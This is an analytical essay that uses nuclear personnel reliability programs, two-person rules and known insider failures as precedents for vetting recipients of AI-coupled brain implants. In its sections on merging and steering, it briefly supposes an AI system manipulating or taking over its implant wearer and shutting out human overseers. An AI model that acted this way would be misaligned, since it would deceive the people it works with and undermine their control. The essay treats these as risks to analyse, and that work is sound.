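# Personnel reliability programs and security vetting as precedents for screening people with AI-coupled brain implants

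## Brain implants coupled to AI, and why their recipients might be vetted

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads brain activity into a computer, writes signals into the brain, or does both. An AI-coupled brain implant is a surgically placed BCI that exchanges signals between a person's brain and an AI system. Implants already let some paralyzed people move a cursor, send texts or speak. Some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI hope that implants or other methods could make a person's thinking much more capable, and that these augmented people could keep pace with AI systems or help make them safe. The first augmented people would probably be few, and they might hold unusual power over everyone else. This raises the question of vetting, which means checking whether a person is trustworthy enough for some power or kind of access, both before they get it and while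 they have it.

Governments and laboratories have vetted people for sensitive jobs for decades. The US Defense Department runs a Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which certifies and monitors the people who work with nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies investigate applicants' pasts and give many of them polygraph tests. Laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens screen their scientists. These systems are the closest precedents for vetting people with brain implants, though none was designed for that purpose. Official inquiries have examined their worst failures in detail.

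### What an implant reads and writes

A brain-computer interface creates a pathway between the brain and outside equipment that bypasses the peripheral nerves and muscles, as the Tsinghua University engineer Hong Bo explains in People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*. A person with a damaged spinal cord can still try to move a hand, and the attempt produces activity in the brain's movement areas. Electrodes pick up that activity, software decodes it into a command, and the command drives a cursor, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice.

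How much the electrodes pick up depends on where they sit. Dohle, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, reviewed 112 studies, most of which used micro-electrode arrays that can detect single neurons firing. Electrodes on the brain's surface or on a stent inside a blood vessel record the slower rhythms of many cells together, not individual neurons. Scalp electrodes need no surgery, but the skull filters the signal and it is hard to tell where in the brain it came from.

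Most of this work involves only reading brain activity. Some research systems also write to the brain by stimulating it, for instance to give the user of a robotic hand a sense of touch. The difference matters a great deal for security, because a device that only reads can leak what is in someone's head, while one that writes might change it.

AI already helps interpret signals from brain implants. In the experiment behind Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, an AI model guessed which keys two paralyzed participants were trying to press, and one of them typed 22 words a minute with an error in 1.6 percent of words. That model translated brain signals into text. The proposals from AI safety need a different kind of system, one that works more like a colleague.

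### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Dohle and colleagues found only 80 people worldwide who had ever received an implanted BCI for paralysis or loss of speech. Based on developers' reports, the number has since passed 100.

Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded, implanted its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. Two years later it had 21 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a fan site's digest of the company's announcements. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the company had more than 30 by November 25, 2026, and that it announced the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it to begin the country's first "pivotal" trial of an implantable brain-computer interface (BCI). A pivotal trial is the large study the FDA wants before it lets a company sell a device.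 Neuralink's is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

China got to market first when its regulator approved NEO in March 2026. The coin-sized implant sits outside the membrane around the brain and lets people with spinal injuries grasp things with an air-driven glove. Surgeons had implanted it 36 times by then, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*. In June the regulator issued rules for classifying brain-computer interfaces, and in July a second Chinese implant, from the Shanghai firm NeuroXess, entered fast-track review, according to *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026).

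Other firms are at earlier stages. The first long-term recipient of an implant from the Texas company Paradromics got it in June and now makes phone calls in a synthesized voice (Paradromics, 2026). Synchron threads a stent-like device up through the jugular vein, so surgeons need not open the skull. Ten people received the first version and used it to email, browse and shop. In November 2026 the company paused trials of the second version because a cable inside the body was not carrying signals well enough, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Synchron said it had found no safety problem.

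Merge Labs has the most explicit ambitions regarding AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first funding round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. OpenAI is an investor, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. The company wants to use ultrasound and keep hardware out of brain tissue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so its product may not be an implant in the usual sense, but the case for vetting its users would be much the same.

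These implants are far from providing a large gain in general intelligence. An able-bodied person with a mouse conveys about 8 to 10 bits of information per second. By Neuralink's figures, several of its participants have reached that range and one has exceeded it. The fastest speech decoding that Dohle and colleagues found ran at 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, or 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. These are wonderful results for a person who cannot move or talk, but a healthy person with the same implant would gain roughly the equivalent of a second mouse. Vance's profile of Arbaugh, *The Merge*, describes AI "fused right into his brain", but the device in the profile reads his motor cortex so that he can move a cursor and play chess, and doesn't make him better at chess.

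Healthy people would also have reason to hesitate before getting an implant. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that studies of these devices are small and sometimes count the same patients twice, that long-term follow-up is incomplete, and that users can lose functions they have come to depend on. Tu declines to call any type of implant generally safe.

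The recipients are patients, and doctors choose them on medical grounds. Neuralink's first trial, according to Veeva's listing, excludes healthy volunteers and requires participants to have had severe quadriplegia for at least a year. Mount Sinai's *INdependence Through Endovascular Neuroprosthetic Technology (INTENT)* describes a trial of an implant placed through the blood vessels. Its participants must have ALS and a life expectancy of more than a year. There would be little point in checking the loyalties of such patients.

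That could change without a deliberate decision. Paradromics says that the platform it now uses to restore speech will eventually "power direct AI interaction". Binkley, Politz and Green (2021), in *Who, If Not the FDA, Should Regulate Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Devices?*, argue that no clear line separates therapy from enhancement. Their example is a dementia device that gives its user better than average cognition. The FDA would assess whether such a device was safe and effective. Binkley and colleagues think the agency is neither accustomed nor competent to assess the device's effects on society, and they want a new body to do that. A system built to approve devices also has no obvious place for deciding whether a particular user could be trusted with one.

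### Three roles for BCIs in AI safety

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the writer niplav, collects the arguments for and against using BCIs for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. It uses three categories from an earlier essay: enhancement, merging, and BCIs as an aid to alignment.

The simplest proposal is enhancement. Implants that made researchers faster or cleverer might let them solve alignment before AI became dangerous. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that participants also imagined linking researchers' brains so that they could share context directly. But the same implants would also help the people who are making AI more powerful. niplav thinks that implants that raised intelligence without raising wisdom would have a net benefit of about zero if everyone had them. The balance looks better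 if one group gets a strong lead and supplies implants only to people who work on safety. The best case for enhancement therefore depends on someone selecting who receives the implants.

Merging is harder to define, and niplav complains that nobody has written out what it means. One version gives an augmented human the riskiest part of an AI system's work, such as long-term planning. Another lets a human override the AI's decisions through the implant. niplav mainly objects that most such schemes only speed up interaction with a computer. If an implant doubles the speed at which a person can supervise an AI, the advantage is gone once the AI is twice as capable. An AI system whose goals conflict with the human's also has a reason to exclude the human. Merging therefore seems to help only where the AI is already fairly safe.

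The remaining role is to help AI learn human values. An AI system could show a person possible outcomes and read their reactions from their brain, and developers could train the system on those reactions. Some workshop participants wanted to do this across whole populations, with cheap devices that measure well-being. niplav doubts that the brain stores its ultimate values in a form that a machine could read, separate from its habits and its plans for reaching goals. This role calls for many ordinary people more than for a few extraordinary ones, so vetting matters less, though the people who supplied the signals would influence the values the AI learned.

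None of the three approaches is close to being ready. The workshop's participants mostly ranked the ones with the greatest potential last for feasibility and speed. They also warned that the hardware might arrive after artificial general intelligence. A two-hour discussion among sixteen people is weak evidence, but niplav, working separately, also ended up doubtful. The case for vetting depends on enhancement working at all.

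### A dozen people with an implant

Suppose an AI company has a working implant that lets an AI system supply facts, calculations and draft plans in response to the wearer's thoughts. The surgery is risky and the hardware scarce, so only twelve researchers get it, and their job is to check whether the company's next AI systems are safe. Within a year they can do in an afternoon what takes their colleagues a month, and the colleagues can no longer follow their reasoning well enough to criticize it. Managers begin to approve the group's conclusions because there is nobody else to ask. The twelve also hold passwords to the company's computers, decide which AI systems the company releases to the public, and understand the implant better than anyone who might want to switch it off.

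Each of the twelve is now an insider, a person with authorized access who could misuse it. One of them could hide a flaw in an AI system, copy the system for a foreign government, or write the rules for who gets the next twelve implants. Passwords and locked doors offer little protection against people who are allowed past them, and supervision works only while the supervisor can tell good work from bad.

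The scenario is invented, but its elements are not far-fetched given the premise. niplav thinks any attempt to make some humans superintelligent would most likely produce a small group of them, and fears its members might become "drunk with power". Binkley and colleagues foresee a split between "enhanced" and "standard" human beings.

There is a good reply to all this, and niplav's own argument about merging supplies it. If an implant is only a faster keyboard, then the power in the scenario comes from the AI system, and a dozen people typing at it would be nearly as dangerous. In that case the company should vet everyone who controls the AI and not bother about who has had surgery. Vetting for the implant as such makes sense to the extent that the implant gives its wearers something that other people with access to the same AI lack. Nobody knows yet whether it would. (Who should be enhanced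 first, and whether anyone should be choosing, is a separate dispute.)

### Four ways a recipient could fail

"Untrustworthy" covers several quite different problems, and a screen that is good at catching one of them may be useless against another.

**Impairment.** The person means well but is no longer fit for the work, because of illness, drink, exhaustion or depression. Colleagues can often see it, and the person may ask for help if asking does not end their career. An implant adds a new cause. Several of the threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out within weeks of surgery and he lost control of the cursor, until Neuralink rewrote its decoding software. A comparable fault in an implant that took part in reasoning could degrade the wearer's judgment, which is much harder to notice than a cursor that has stopped moving. There are also reports of personality change after implantation. Someone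 who was fit on the day of the interview may not be fit a year later, and this is the main reason for continuous evaluation: checking a person throughout their service, through observation, reports and records. (The US clearance system calls it continuous vetting.)

Some people betray their organization for personal ends: money, revenge, excitement or power. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, is a familiar example. Such people lie about what they are doing, so asking them is of little use. Investigators have to look for traces such as unexplained money or searches of files that the job did not require. People with AI-coupled implants might be better than most at avoiding leaving such traces.

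**Defiance on principle.** The person decides that the institution is doing wrong and acts against it, as Edward Snowden did when he gave journalists classified documents about US surveillance. This category is awkward because defiance is not always a failure. A company or government might use augmented people for something terrible, and we would want them to refuse. Screening out everyone capable of defiance would leave a group that carries out any order.

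**Steering** means that somebody or something else acts through the person. Spies have long done this with blackmail and flattery. An implant offers a more direct route, and Binkley and colleagues say that security against hacking would be vital even if society accepted enhancement. The AI system itself might also steer the person. niplav argues that people have had long practice at resisting manipulation through speech but none at resisting it at the level of neurons, so an AI system that could write to the brain might take a person over even through a narrow channel. A read-only implant would block that route, but the AI could still shape what the person sees on a screen, as it could for anyone who works with it. OpenAI expects interfaces like Merge's to rely on AI that interprets the user's intent, and such software can also misstate that intent. Steering is hard to detect through vetting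 because the person may be entirely honest. They could pass every interview and polygraph because they believe the ideas are their own. Somebody would have to inspect the implant and the AI system as well as the wearer.

Some real cases fit more than one category. Bruce Ivins, the Army microbiologist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had a psychiatric history and, according to investigators, personal motives.

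### The arithmetic of screening

Any screen flags some trustworthy people as threats (false positives) and passes some real threats (false negatives). The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the screened group who really are threats.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the twelve implants and 10 of them are threats, a base rate of 1 percent. A decent screen might catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag a tenth of the other 990. It would then flag 107 people, 99 of whom are not threats. Most of the people flagged are trustworthy because trustworthy applicants are so much more common. These numbers are made up, but the pattern holds whenever the base rate is low.

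This is more tolerable than it sounds for a company with twelve places to fill, because it can reject all 107 and choose from the remaining 893, who include 2 threats. If it chooses at random, the screen lowers the chance of selecting at least one threat from about 11 percent to under 3 percent. However, the 99 are rejected unfairly.

Once the implants are in, the company no longer has spare candidates, only twelve recipients. A false alarm about one of them could mean removing, perhaps by surgery, a faculty that the person has come to think with. The company would therefore be slow to act on a doubtful signal, even when the threat was real. This suggests making the screening strictest before the operation, but impairment and steering may not begin until afterward.

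Nobody can replace the invented numbers with real ones, because no augmented population exists from which to measure a base rate or test a screen. Current implant patients are no substitute, since their implants give them no special power over others. The evidence has to come by analogy from people with other kinds of dangerous access, and the analogy is better for some failures than for others. Military commanders know a lot about drunk or despairing subordinates, and counterintelligence officers know something about colleagues who sell secrets. Nobody has comparable experience with people whom an AI system steers through a brain implant.

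## The Personnel Reliability Program for nuclear weapons

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) gives military commanders much of their practice at judging subordinates with dangerous access. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended May 2022) sets the current rules for people who work with nuclear weapons, the systems that carry launch orders, or material that could be used to make a bomb. Commanders must decide whether a person is fit for this work and keep reassessing them for as long as they do it, which makes the program a closer precedent for screening people with brain implants than a one-time background check. The Energy Department has a closely related system for its own nuclear workers, the Human Reliability Program (ClearanceJobs, 2025).

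### Critical and controlled positions

The manual sorts jobs by how much harm the holder could do. Someone in a critical position has access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to misuse it, or can help cause a launch, for instance by controlling codes. Missile crews and bomber pilots hold critical positions. Someone in a controlled position guards the weapons or has access without that technical knowledge, like a crane operator who moves warheads. Cooks and clerks on the same base need no certification.

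Under these rules, a person has "technical knowledge" if they could tamper with a weapon in a way that might escape notice during normal monitoring. The definition therefore depends on what other people could detect. By that standard, all twelve implant recipients in the earlier scenario would hold critical positions, because their colleagues can no longer follow their work well enough to spot sabotage.

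### A lieutenant joins a missile crew

Suppose an Air Force lieutenant is about to join a missile crew. The certifying official, usually the unit's commander, decides whether the lieutenant may do so. The commander first checks that the lieutenant is eligible for a Top Secret clearance (Secret is enough for a controlled position) and that the lieutenant's background investigation was completed within the past five years. If the investigation is late, the commander can grant an interim certification but may not pair the lieutenant with someone else who has only an interim certification.

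A clinician, called the competent medical authority in the manual, reviews the lieutenant's health records, including mental health and dental records. The clinician decides which facts bear on reliability and reports them to the commander, who decides what to do about them. The commander also reads the lieutenant's personnel file and gathers what people on the base know about the lieutenant's behavior.

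The commander must then interview the lieutenant personally and may not make the interview part of a routine welcome briefing. The commander explains why the job matters, what the standards are, and that the lieutenant must report their own problems as well as other people's. The lieutenant also takes a drug test and must show the potential to master the technical work.

The manual sets four qualifying criteria. The lieutenant must be dependable, mentally alert and technically proficient. They must adapt to changes at work, including emergencies. They need good social adjustment, emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment and allegiance to the United States. They must also have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

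That last criterion is a strange reliability standard. Its purpose is obvious, since nuclear deterrence works badly if crews might refuse a lawful order to launch. But moral doubts about nuclear war do not make someone unreliable in the way that heavy drinking does, and the manual nonetheless lists "poor attitude or lack of motivation" among the warning signs of emotional and mental disorder. An AI company that copied the criterion would ask its implant candidates for a positive attitude toward its AI project, and would lose some of the researchers most likely to object if the project went wrong.

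The commander considers nine groups of concerns, which range from debt and drinking to security violations and misuse of computers. Nearly all include grounds for leniency. Debts from a divorce, for example, count for less than unexplained wealth. Only a few rules are absolute. The commander must turn away or remove anyone who has dealt in illegal drugs, has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks, or has had their clearance revoked. The commander must also remove anyone whose reliability they have simply lost confidence in. Under the manual, the commander decides other cases by "an overall common sense judgment".

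### After certification

Close observation begins once the lieutenant is on the job. The commander must see the lieutenant often enough, on duty and off, to form an opinion of them. The lieutenant and their crewmates must report anything that might affect the lieutenant's reliability. By joining the program, the lieutenant has also agreed to let the commander look at their police, credit, employment and medical records. If the lieutenant goes unobserved for a period, the commander has to make up for it, perhaps with another interview or an extra drug test. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and people in some command-and-control jobs also face random polygraph examinations.

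If the lieutenant gets drunk one weekend and starts a fight, the commander must at least suspend them from nuclear duties. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the commander can extend it in three-month steps to a year. If the commander concludes that the lieutenant no longer meets the standards, the next step is decertification. The commander has 15 working days to give the reasons in writing, and a more senior reviewing official must then approve the decision, which goes on the lieutenant's permanent record.

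Decertification can be reversed. If the lieutenant had been diagnosed with alcohol use disorder, they could apply to return after intensive treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favorable psychological evaluation. The head of the service would have to agree, and the lieutenant would have to repeat the whole initial screening.

An AI company could copy most of these steps for people with implants without much trouble. Suspension is the exception. The commander can send the lieutenant to a desk for three months and nothing is lost except some labor, whereas a company that suspended an implant recipient would have to decide whether to switch the implant off, and might not know what that would do to the person. (The medical side of this comes later.)

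### What the removal figures can show

Herbert Abrams of Stanford University compiled the Defense Department's decertification figures for 1975 to 1990 in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991). In 1975, the program covered 119,625 people and commanders decertified 5,128 of them, or 4.3 percent. In 1990, it covered 66,510 people and commanders decertified 1,900, or 2.9 percent. The program shrank mainly because the country had fewer weapons at fewer sites and used more automated alarms in place of guards.

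| Reason for decertification, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The counts by reason and Abrams's yearly figures each add up to 66,133 people, but the original table lists a total of 66,503. The shares here are based on 66,133.

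The 1,900 people in the 1990 figure were those whom commanders caught over the course of a year, so the figure doesn't support Abrams's conclusion that the nuclear forces contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time. The number on duty on a given day depends on how long each person served between becoming unfit and losing certification, and Abrams had no data on that delay. If it averaged six months, about 950 were on duty at a time, and if it averaged two years, about 3,800. Many of the 1,900 were probably not unstable in any ordinary sense either. A sailor removed for a bad attitude, for example, may have been perfectly steady. Psychiatric and behavioral problems accounted for about 27 percent of removals in 1990, or a little over 500 people.

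The bigger problem is that removals count only the people who were caught, not those the program missed. Catching 1,900 unfit people would be excellent if there were 2,000 in total, but poor if there were 10,000. The number of removals doesn't show which is the case, so Abrams's estimate could be too high or much too low.

The falling removal rate is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that commanders had grown lax or that initial screening had improved. Abrams found no evidence of laxity and attributed the decline mostly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. That seems right, because removals for drugs fell sharply while removals for alcohol rose. But this explains why commanders found fewer drug users without showing how many other unfit people they overlooked.

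Comparable yearly totals after 1990 are hard to find, although the manual still requires each service to report its decertifications by cause.

### Bangor, 1989–90

Abrams's paper opens with a series of deaths connected with Bangor, a submarine base in Washington State where 1,024 certified people were responsible for about 1,700 nuclear weapons.

In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in the head with his rifle while on duty in a guard tower. Over the previous several weeks he had spoken of suicide, pushed a needle and thread into his arms, and told people he had lived before, as a soldier who died in Vietnam. His co-workers did not report this behavior. A report would have led to his decertification.

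In July Tommy Metcalf suffocated an elderly couple in their home after answering their advertisement. He belonged to the crew that would carry out an order to fire the 24 nuclear missiles on the submarine Alaska. The Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found nothing wrong with how it had screened him. In August police arrested William Pawlyk, a reserve commander who had earlier led a submarine group at Bangor, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death.

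In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, who served on the submarine Michigan in the same kind of job as Metcalf, shot two crewmates dead. He killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another pistol, and then killed himself. A lawyer for his family disputed this account and argued that he was a murder victim too. Navy investigators learned afterward that people knew Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

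All four men had been through PRP certification, and recent reviews had turned up no reason to revoke it. None of them tried to misuse a nuclear weapon. Four cases around one base are weak evidence of how common such people are, especially since Abrams chose Bangor because of what happened there, but they are more useful as evidence of how the program fails.

The people around Jelly and Drizpaul had the relevant information and needed no special training to see that something was wrong, but they kept it to themselves. They may have done so out of loyalty, reluctance to wreck someone's career, or a habit of treating wild talk as a joke. Better reporting might have caught both. Metcalf's case is more discouraging because, if the Navy's review was right, there was nothing to report.

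Abrams wanted every candidate to have a physician's examination, an interview to assess emotional stability, and standardized psychological tests. The current manual requires psychological screening, but it prescribes no standard test, and clinicians can usually work from existing records.

### Suspended for a sprained ankle

One response to Bangor would be to act on every possible sign of trouble. The Air Force drifted into something like this after 2007, when it moved nuclear weapons from a base in North Dakota to one in Louisiana without authorization and the Pentagon stepped up its inspections of nuclear units.

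A team that visited nuclear bases and spoke with the people who worked there for an independent Department of Defense review (2014) found that commanders were suspending people from nuclear duty for sprained ankles and broken fingers. Even an eye exam could lead to suspension, because the doctor might dilate the pupils. Many units suspended people for any medical or dental appointment off the base and made them report to the medical staff before returning to duty. Some conscientious people skipped treatment they needed to avoid leaving their teams short-handed. Others learned they could get out of an unpleasant shift by saying they felt stressed, which the troops called "playing the card". The team concluded that the program as practiced was "enormously wasteful, harmful, and does not achieve its intended purpose".

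The inspections explain much of this. Inspectors went through hundreds of medical files looking for mistakes, and one person's mistake could earn an entire submarine or air wing an unsatisfactory rating. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors, mentions inspectors who objected to the color of ink on a form. A commander might fail an inspection for suspending too few people, but lost only some labor by suspending too many. The commanders themselves thought stress from work, money and family was a much greater danger than a prescription drug.

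These false positives also produce false negatives, because a person who avoids the doctor to stay on duty hides the kind of information the program exists to collect. The incentive to hide problems would be far stronger for someone with an AI-coupled implant, who might lose the implant after admitting to a strange episode, whereas a lieutenant who admits to a bad month risks temporary desk duty.

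The Pentagon rewrote the rules in response. The 2015 manual no longer requires commanders to temporarily decertify someone as soon as they receive any apparently damaging information about that person, and it forbids units to add their own requirements. Inspectors now spend less time on files and more time asking people what they would do in a given situation. Officials at one missile wing told GAO that their people had become more comfortable admitting mistakes. One wing's account of itself isn't strong evidence, but the change they reported is in the right direction.

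The Air Force also took its guards out of the PRP and put them under its existing rules for carrying firearms, which it had expanded to cover nuclear duty. This is one reason the PRP covered only 10,603 people by the end of 2016. When it made the change, the Air Force reexamined 3,167 security personnel who had earlier failed to qualify or lost their certification, and found that 2,628 of them, or 83 percent, could now be eligible. Some had presumably recovered from an injury or an illness. The Air Force had also stopped treating certain conditions as disqualifying, and a shortage of guards gave it a reason to be lenient. Whichever of these reasons applied, most of these people did not have a permanent defect of character, which is another reason not to read Abrams's removal figures as a count of dangerous people.

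### When everyone in the unit knows

The program depends on peers to notice and report bad behavior. In 2014 the Air Force found that this can fail when the peers are behaving badly too.

From November 2011 to November 2013, missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana shared answers to their monthly proficiency exams. Four junior officers known as the "librarians" allegedly supplied the answers, partly by text message, according to PBS. *Air Force Relieves, Disciplines Officers in Cheating Scandal* (Garamone, 2014) reported that investigators implicated 100 officers and cleared nine of them, though other official counts are somewhat lower. The 100 were about half of the launch officers on the base, according to *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014). Some had cheated and others had only known about it. Air Force Global Strike Command announced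 that none of the first 34 officers identified had reported the sharing. All 34 lost their certification.

These officers held critical positions and were supposed to be watching one another. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015), written by a member of the investigating team, reports that none of them cheated in order to pass. They wanted perfect scores, because commanders treated anything less as a failure and promotions depended on them. Peer observation picks out people who depart from what is normal in a group, but cheating had become normal at Malmstrom, so an officer who refused to cheat would have been the one who stood out.

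General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile force, said the cheating never put the safety or security of the weapons at risk. He may well be right, since the officers could apparently have passed the exams honestly. But if dozens of certified officers will stay silent for two years about something fairly minor, it is hard to be sure that they would report a peer for something serious. The Air Force has since replaced the monthly exams with extra practice in a simulator.

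A drug ring at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming also went unnoticed for months. Airmen in the force that guarded nuclear missiles there bought, sold and took LSD in 2015 and early 2016, according to court records that the Associated Press obtained and the Los Angeles Times (2018) published. The Air Force disciplined fourteen airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. Nobody accused them of taking drugs on duty. It is unclear whether any of them held PRP certification, and the Air Force was moving its guards out of the program at about that time.

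The PRP is stricter about LSD than about almost anything else, because LSD is the best-known drug that can cause flashbacks. A single past use disqualifies a person permanently unless the service grants an exception. But the Pentagon dropped LSD from its standard drug tests in 2006 because so few people were testing positive, so routine testing could not detect people who broke the rule.

Both groups were discovered by accident, not through a colleague's report to a commander. Agents investigating drugs found the exam answers on the Malmstrom officers' phones. At F.E. Warren, one airman posted a Snapchat video of himself smoking marijuana, although the ring's leader had made "no social media at all" the first rule.

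An AI company with twelve implant recipients should worry about this more than the Air Force did. The twelve would be a small, proud group with similar jobs and a common interest in keeping their implants. If they all came to think a safety rule was pointless, each might see the others break it and not think it worth reporting.

### No unauthorized detonation

Defenders of the program have a strong argument in that no unauthorized detonation of a US nuclear weapon is known to have occurred. Abrams's yearly totals add up to roughly 1.6 million person-years of certified service between 1975 and 1990 alone. During that time commanders removed nearly 20,000 people for drug abuse, and it is hard to believe the weapons would have been as safe in their hands. Most of the failures described above happened off duty or involved exam answers.

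Screening is only one of the safeguards against an unstable person setting off a nuclear weapon. When Abrams wrote, launching American land-based missiles took four officers in two separate control centers, and officers in any other center in the squadron could send a command to stop the launch. Many other weapons had locks that opened only with a code from higher authority. The Navy's submarine missiles lacked such locks, but launching them still required the captain and several officers to cooperate. Someone the PRP failed to screen out would usually have faced one of these barriers.

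The record therefore shows that the whole arrangement has worked, but not how much screening contributed. Other countries offer a rough comparison. According to Abrams, Britain in 1991 did not screen its nuclear personnel beyond the normal checks for military service. Britain has had no known unauthorized detonation either, though its much smaller arsenal makes this a weaker test. China relied partly on keeping warheads off its missiles, so a crew would have needed about two hours to launch one.

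The good record would carry over to people with implants only if the barriers did too. A nuclear weapon is a physical object that can be locked up, and everybody agrees on what it would mean to misuse one. The twelve researchers would have access to a company's computers and would give advice that managers followed. The company could lock up some things, such as the files containing its AI systems, but it is much less clear how it could put a barrier around advice. If it adopted the PRP and couldn't build the barriers, it would be relying on screening, and nobody has measured how much screening contributes on its own.

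### Observers who cannot follow the person they observe

Commanders and peers can notice problems under the PRP because they know roughly how a healthy person behaves. Jelly's co-workers needed no psychiatric training to see that he was in trouble when he sewed thread into his arms. The manual defines a certifying official as someone with enough personal contact with subordinates to keep evaluating them, on the assumption that an attentive official will understand the behavior they see.

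With an augmented person that assumption could fail. One of the twelve recipients might stop explaining their reasoning, work through the night, lose patience with old friends and reverse a firm opinion about the safety of an AI system in one afternoon. In an ordinary employee this would be a reason for concern. In the recipient it might be a sign of illness, of an AI system steering them through the implant, or of the implant working as intended. An observer who can't tell these apart may excuse real trouble because brilliant people are odd, or report so much harmless oddity that managers stop listening.

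The PRP also requires commanders to remove anyone whose reliability they lose confidence in. A manager who could not follow the work of any of the twelve might have no confidence in any of them, or might trust them all because their results had been good so far. Neither attitude would help the manager identify the one who had changed.

Augmented people could watch each other, since they could follow a colleague's reasoning and would know what life with the implant is normally like. But as at Malmstrom, the people best placed to understand a problem might also be taking part in it. They might also share a fault if the same AI system were influencing all of them. Outside observers would be more independent but would understand less. A company could use both and compare their reports, but it would still need a way to decide what to do when the augmented observers said a colleague was fine and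 the unaugmented ones were frightened.

Some of the PRP would still work for people with implants. Heavy drinking, gambling debts, threats and talk of suicide look much the same whether or not a person has an implant, so the program's experience with them would still apply, and colleagues would know what to report. Changes in judgment would be harder to recognize. A colleague who heard one of the twelve argue for releasing an AI system that they had called dangerous the week before might not know whether anything was wrong.

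## The two-person rule and the people exempt from it

Besides watching for people who have changed, nuclear forces arrange the work so that one person acting alone should be unable to do much harm. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present at any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be "able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task.

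The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units to mark out "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical components. Each member of a two-person team needs PRP certification, training in nuclear safety and an assignment to the particular task. Members must immediately stop any wrong act they see and report it. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if they touch nothing. Anyone who lacks the qualifications can enter only with a full two-person team as escort, so one certified technician cannot escort an unqualified electrician alone.

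### Two keys, twelve feet apart

The best-known use of the rule is in launching a missile. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a Cold War launch center that is now part of a historic site. An alarm sounds in the underground capsule and a coded message comes over the speaker. The two officers check that the message is authentic, unlock a safe and take out two keys. The commander reads out a series of letters and numbers, and the deputy verifies and repeats each one. Then they turn their keys at the same time. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both. The missiles do not launch until a second "vote" arrives from another capsule or an airborne command center.

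The procedure for today's Minuteman III missiles is similar. According to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, a crew must first use a code to enable the missile, a step one officer compares to cocking a pistol. Two separate crews must then vote to launch.

The system also guards against refusal. If the crew in one capsule tries to block an authorized launch, crews in several others can override it, and an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio if all the crews on the ground are out of action. An officer who refuses to turn a key can therefore withhold one vote but probably can't prevent the launch.

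Launch officers carried pistols and had authority to shoot to prevent sabotage or an unauthorized launch, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*. An officer could also use the pistol to force a partner to turn a key, which would leave the second capsule as the remaining barrier.

### One in a million, on paper

Suppose each member of a pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to misuse a weapon (an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one). If the two are independent, meaning that knowing about one doesn't help predict the other, the chance that both are willing is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. With two such pairs in separate capsules, the chance that all four people are willing is 1 in a trillion.

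But a willing person might win over an unwilling partner by persuasion, bribery or threats. If *p* is the chance that a person is willing, and *q* is the chance that a willing person wins over an unwilling partner, the chance that the pair misuses the weapon is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*. The first term covers pairs who were both willing from the start, and the second covers pairs in which one person wins over the other.

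| Chance of winning over an unwilling partner | Chance that the pair misuses the weapon |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 48,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Certain | about 1 in 500 |

Even if persuasion works only one time in a hundred, the pair is about 20 times as dangerous as it would be if the two acted independently. If it works half the time, the pair is exactly as dangerous as one person alone. If it works more often than that, adding the second person increases the danger, because either one might try to persuade the other.

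Several nuclear rules make sense as ways to keep partners independent. The Department of Defense bans pairing two people with only interim certification, who would both have the same gap in their vetting. The Air Force separates the people who install tamper-evident seals from those who store and count them.

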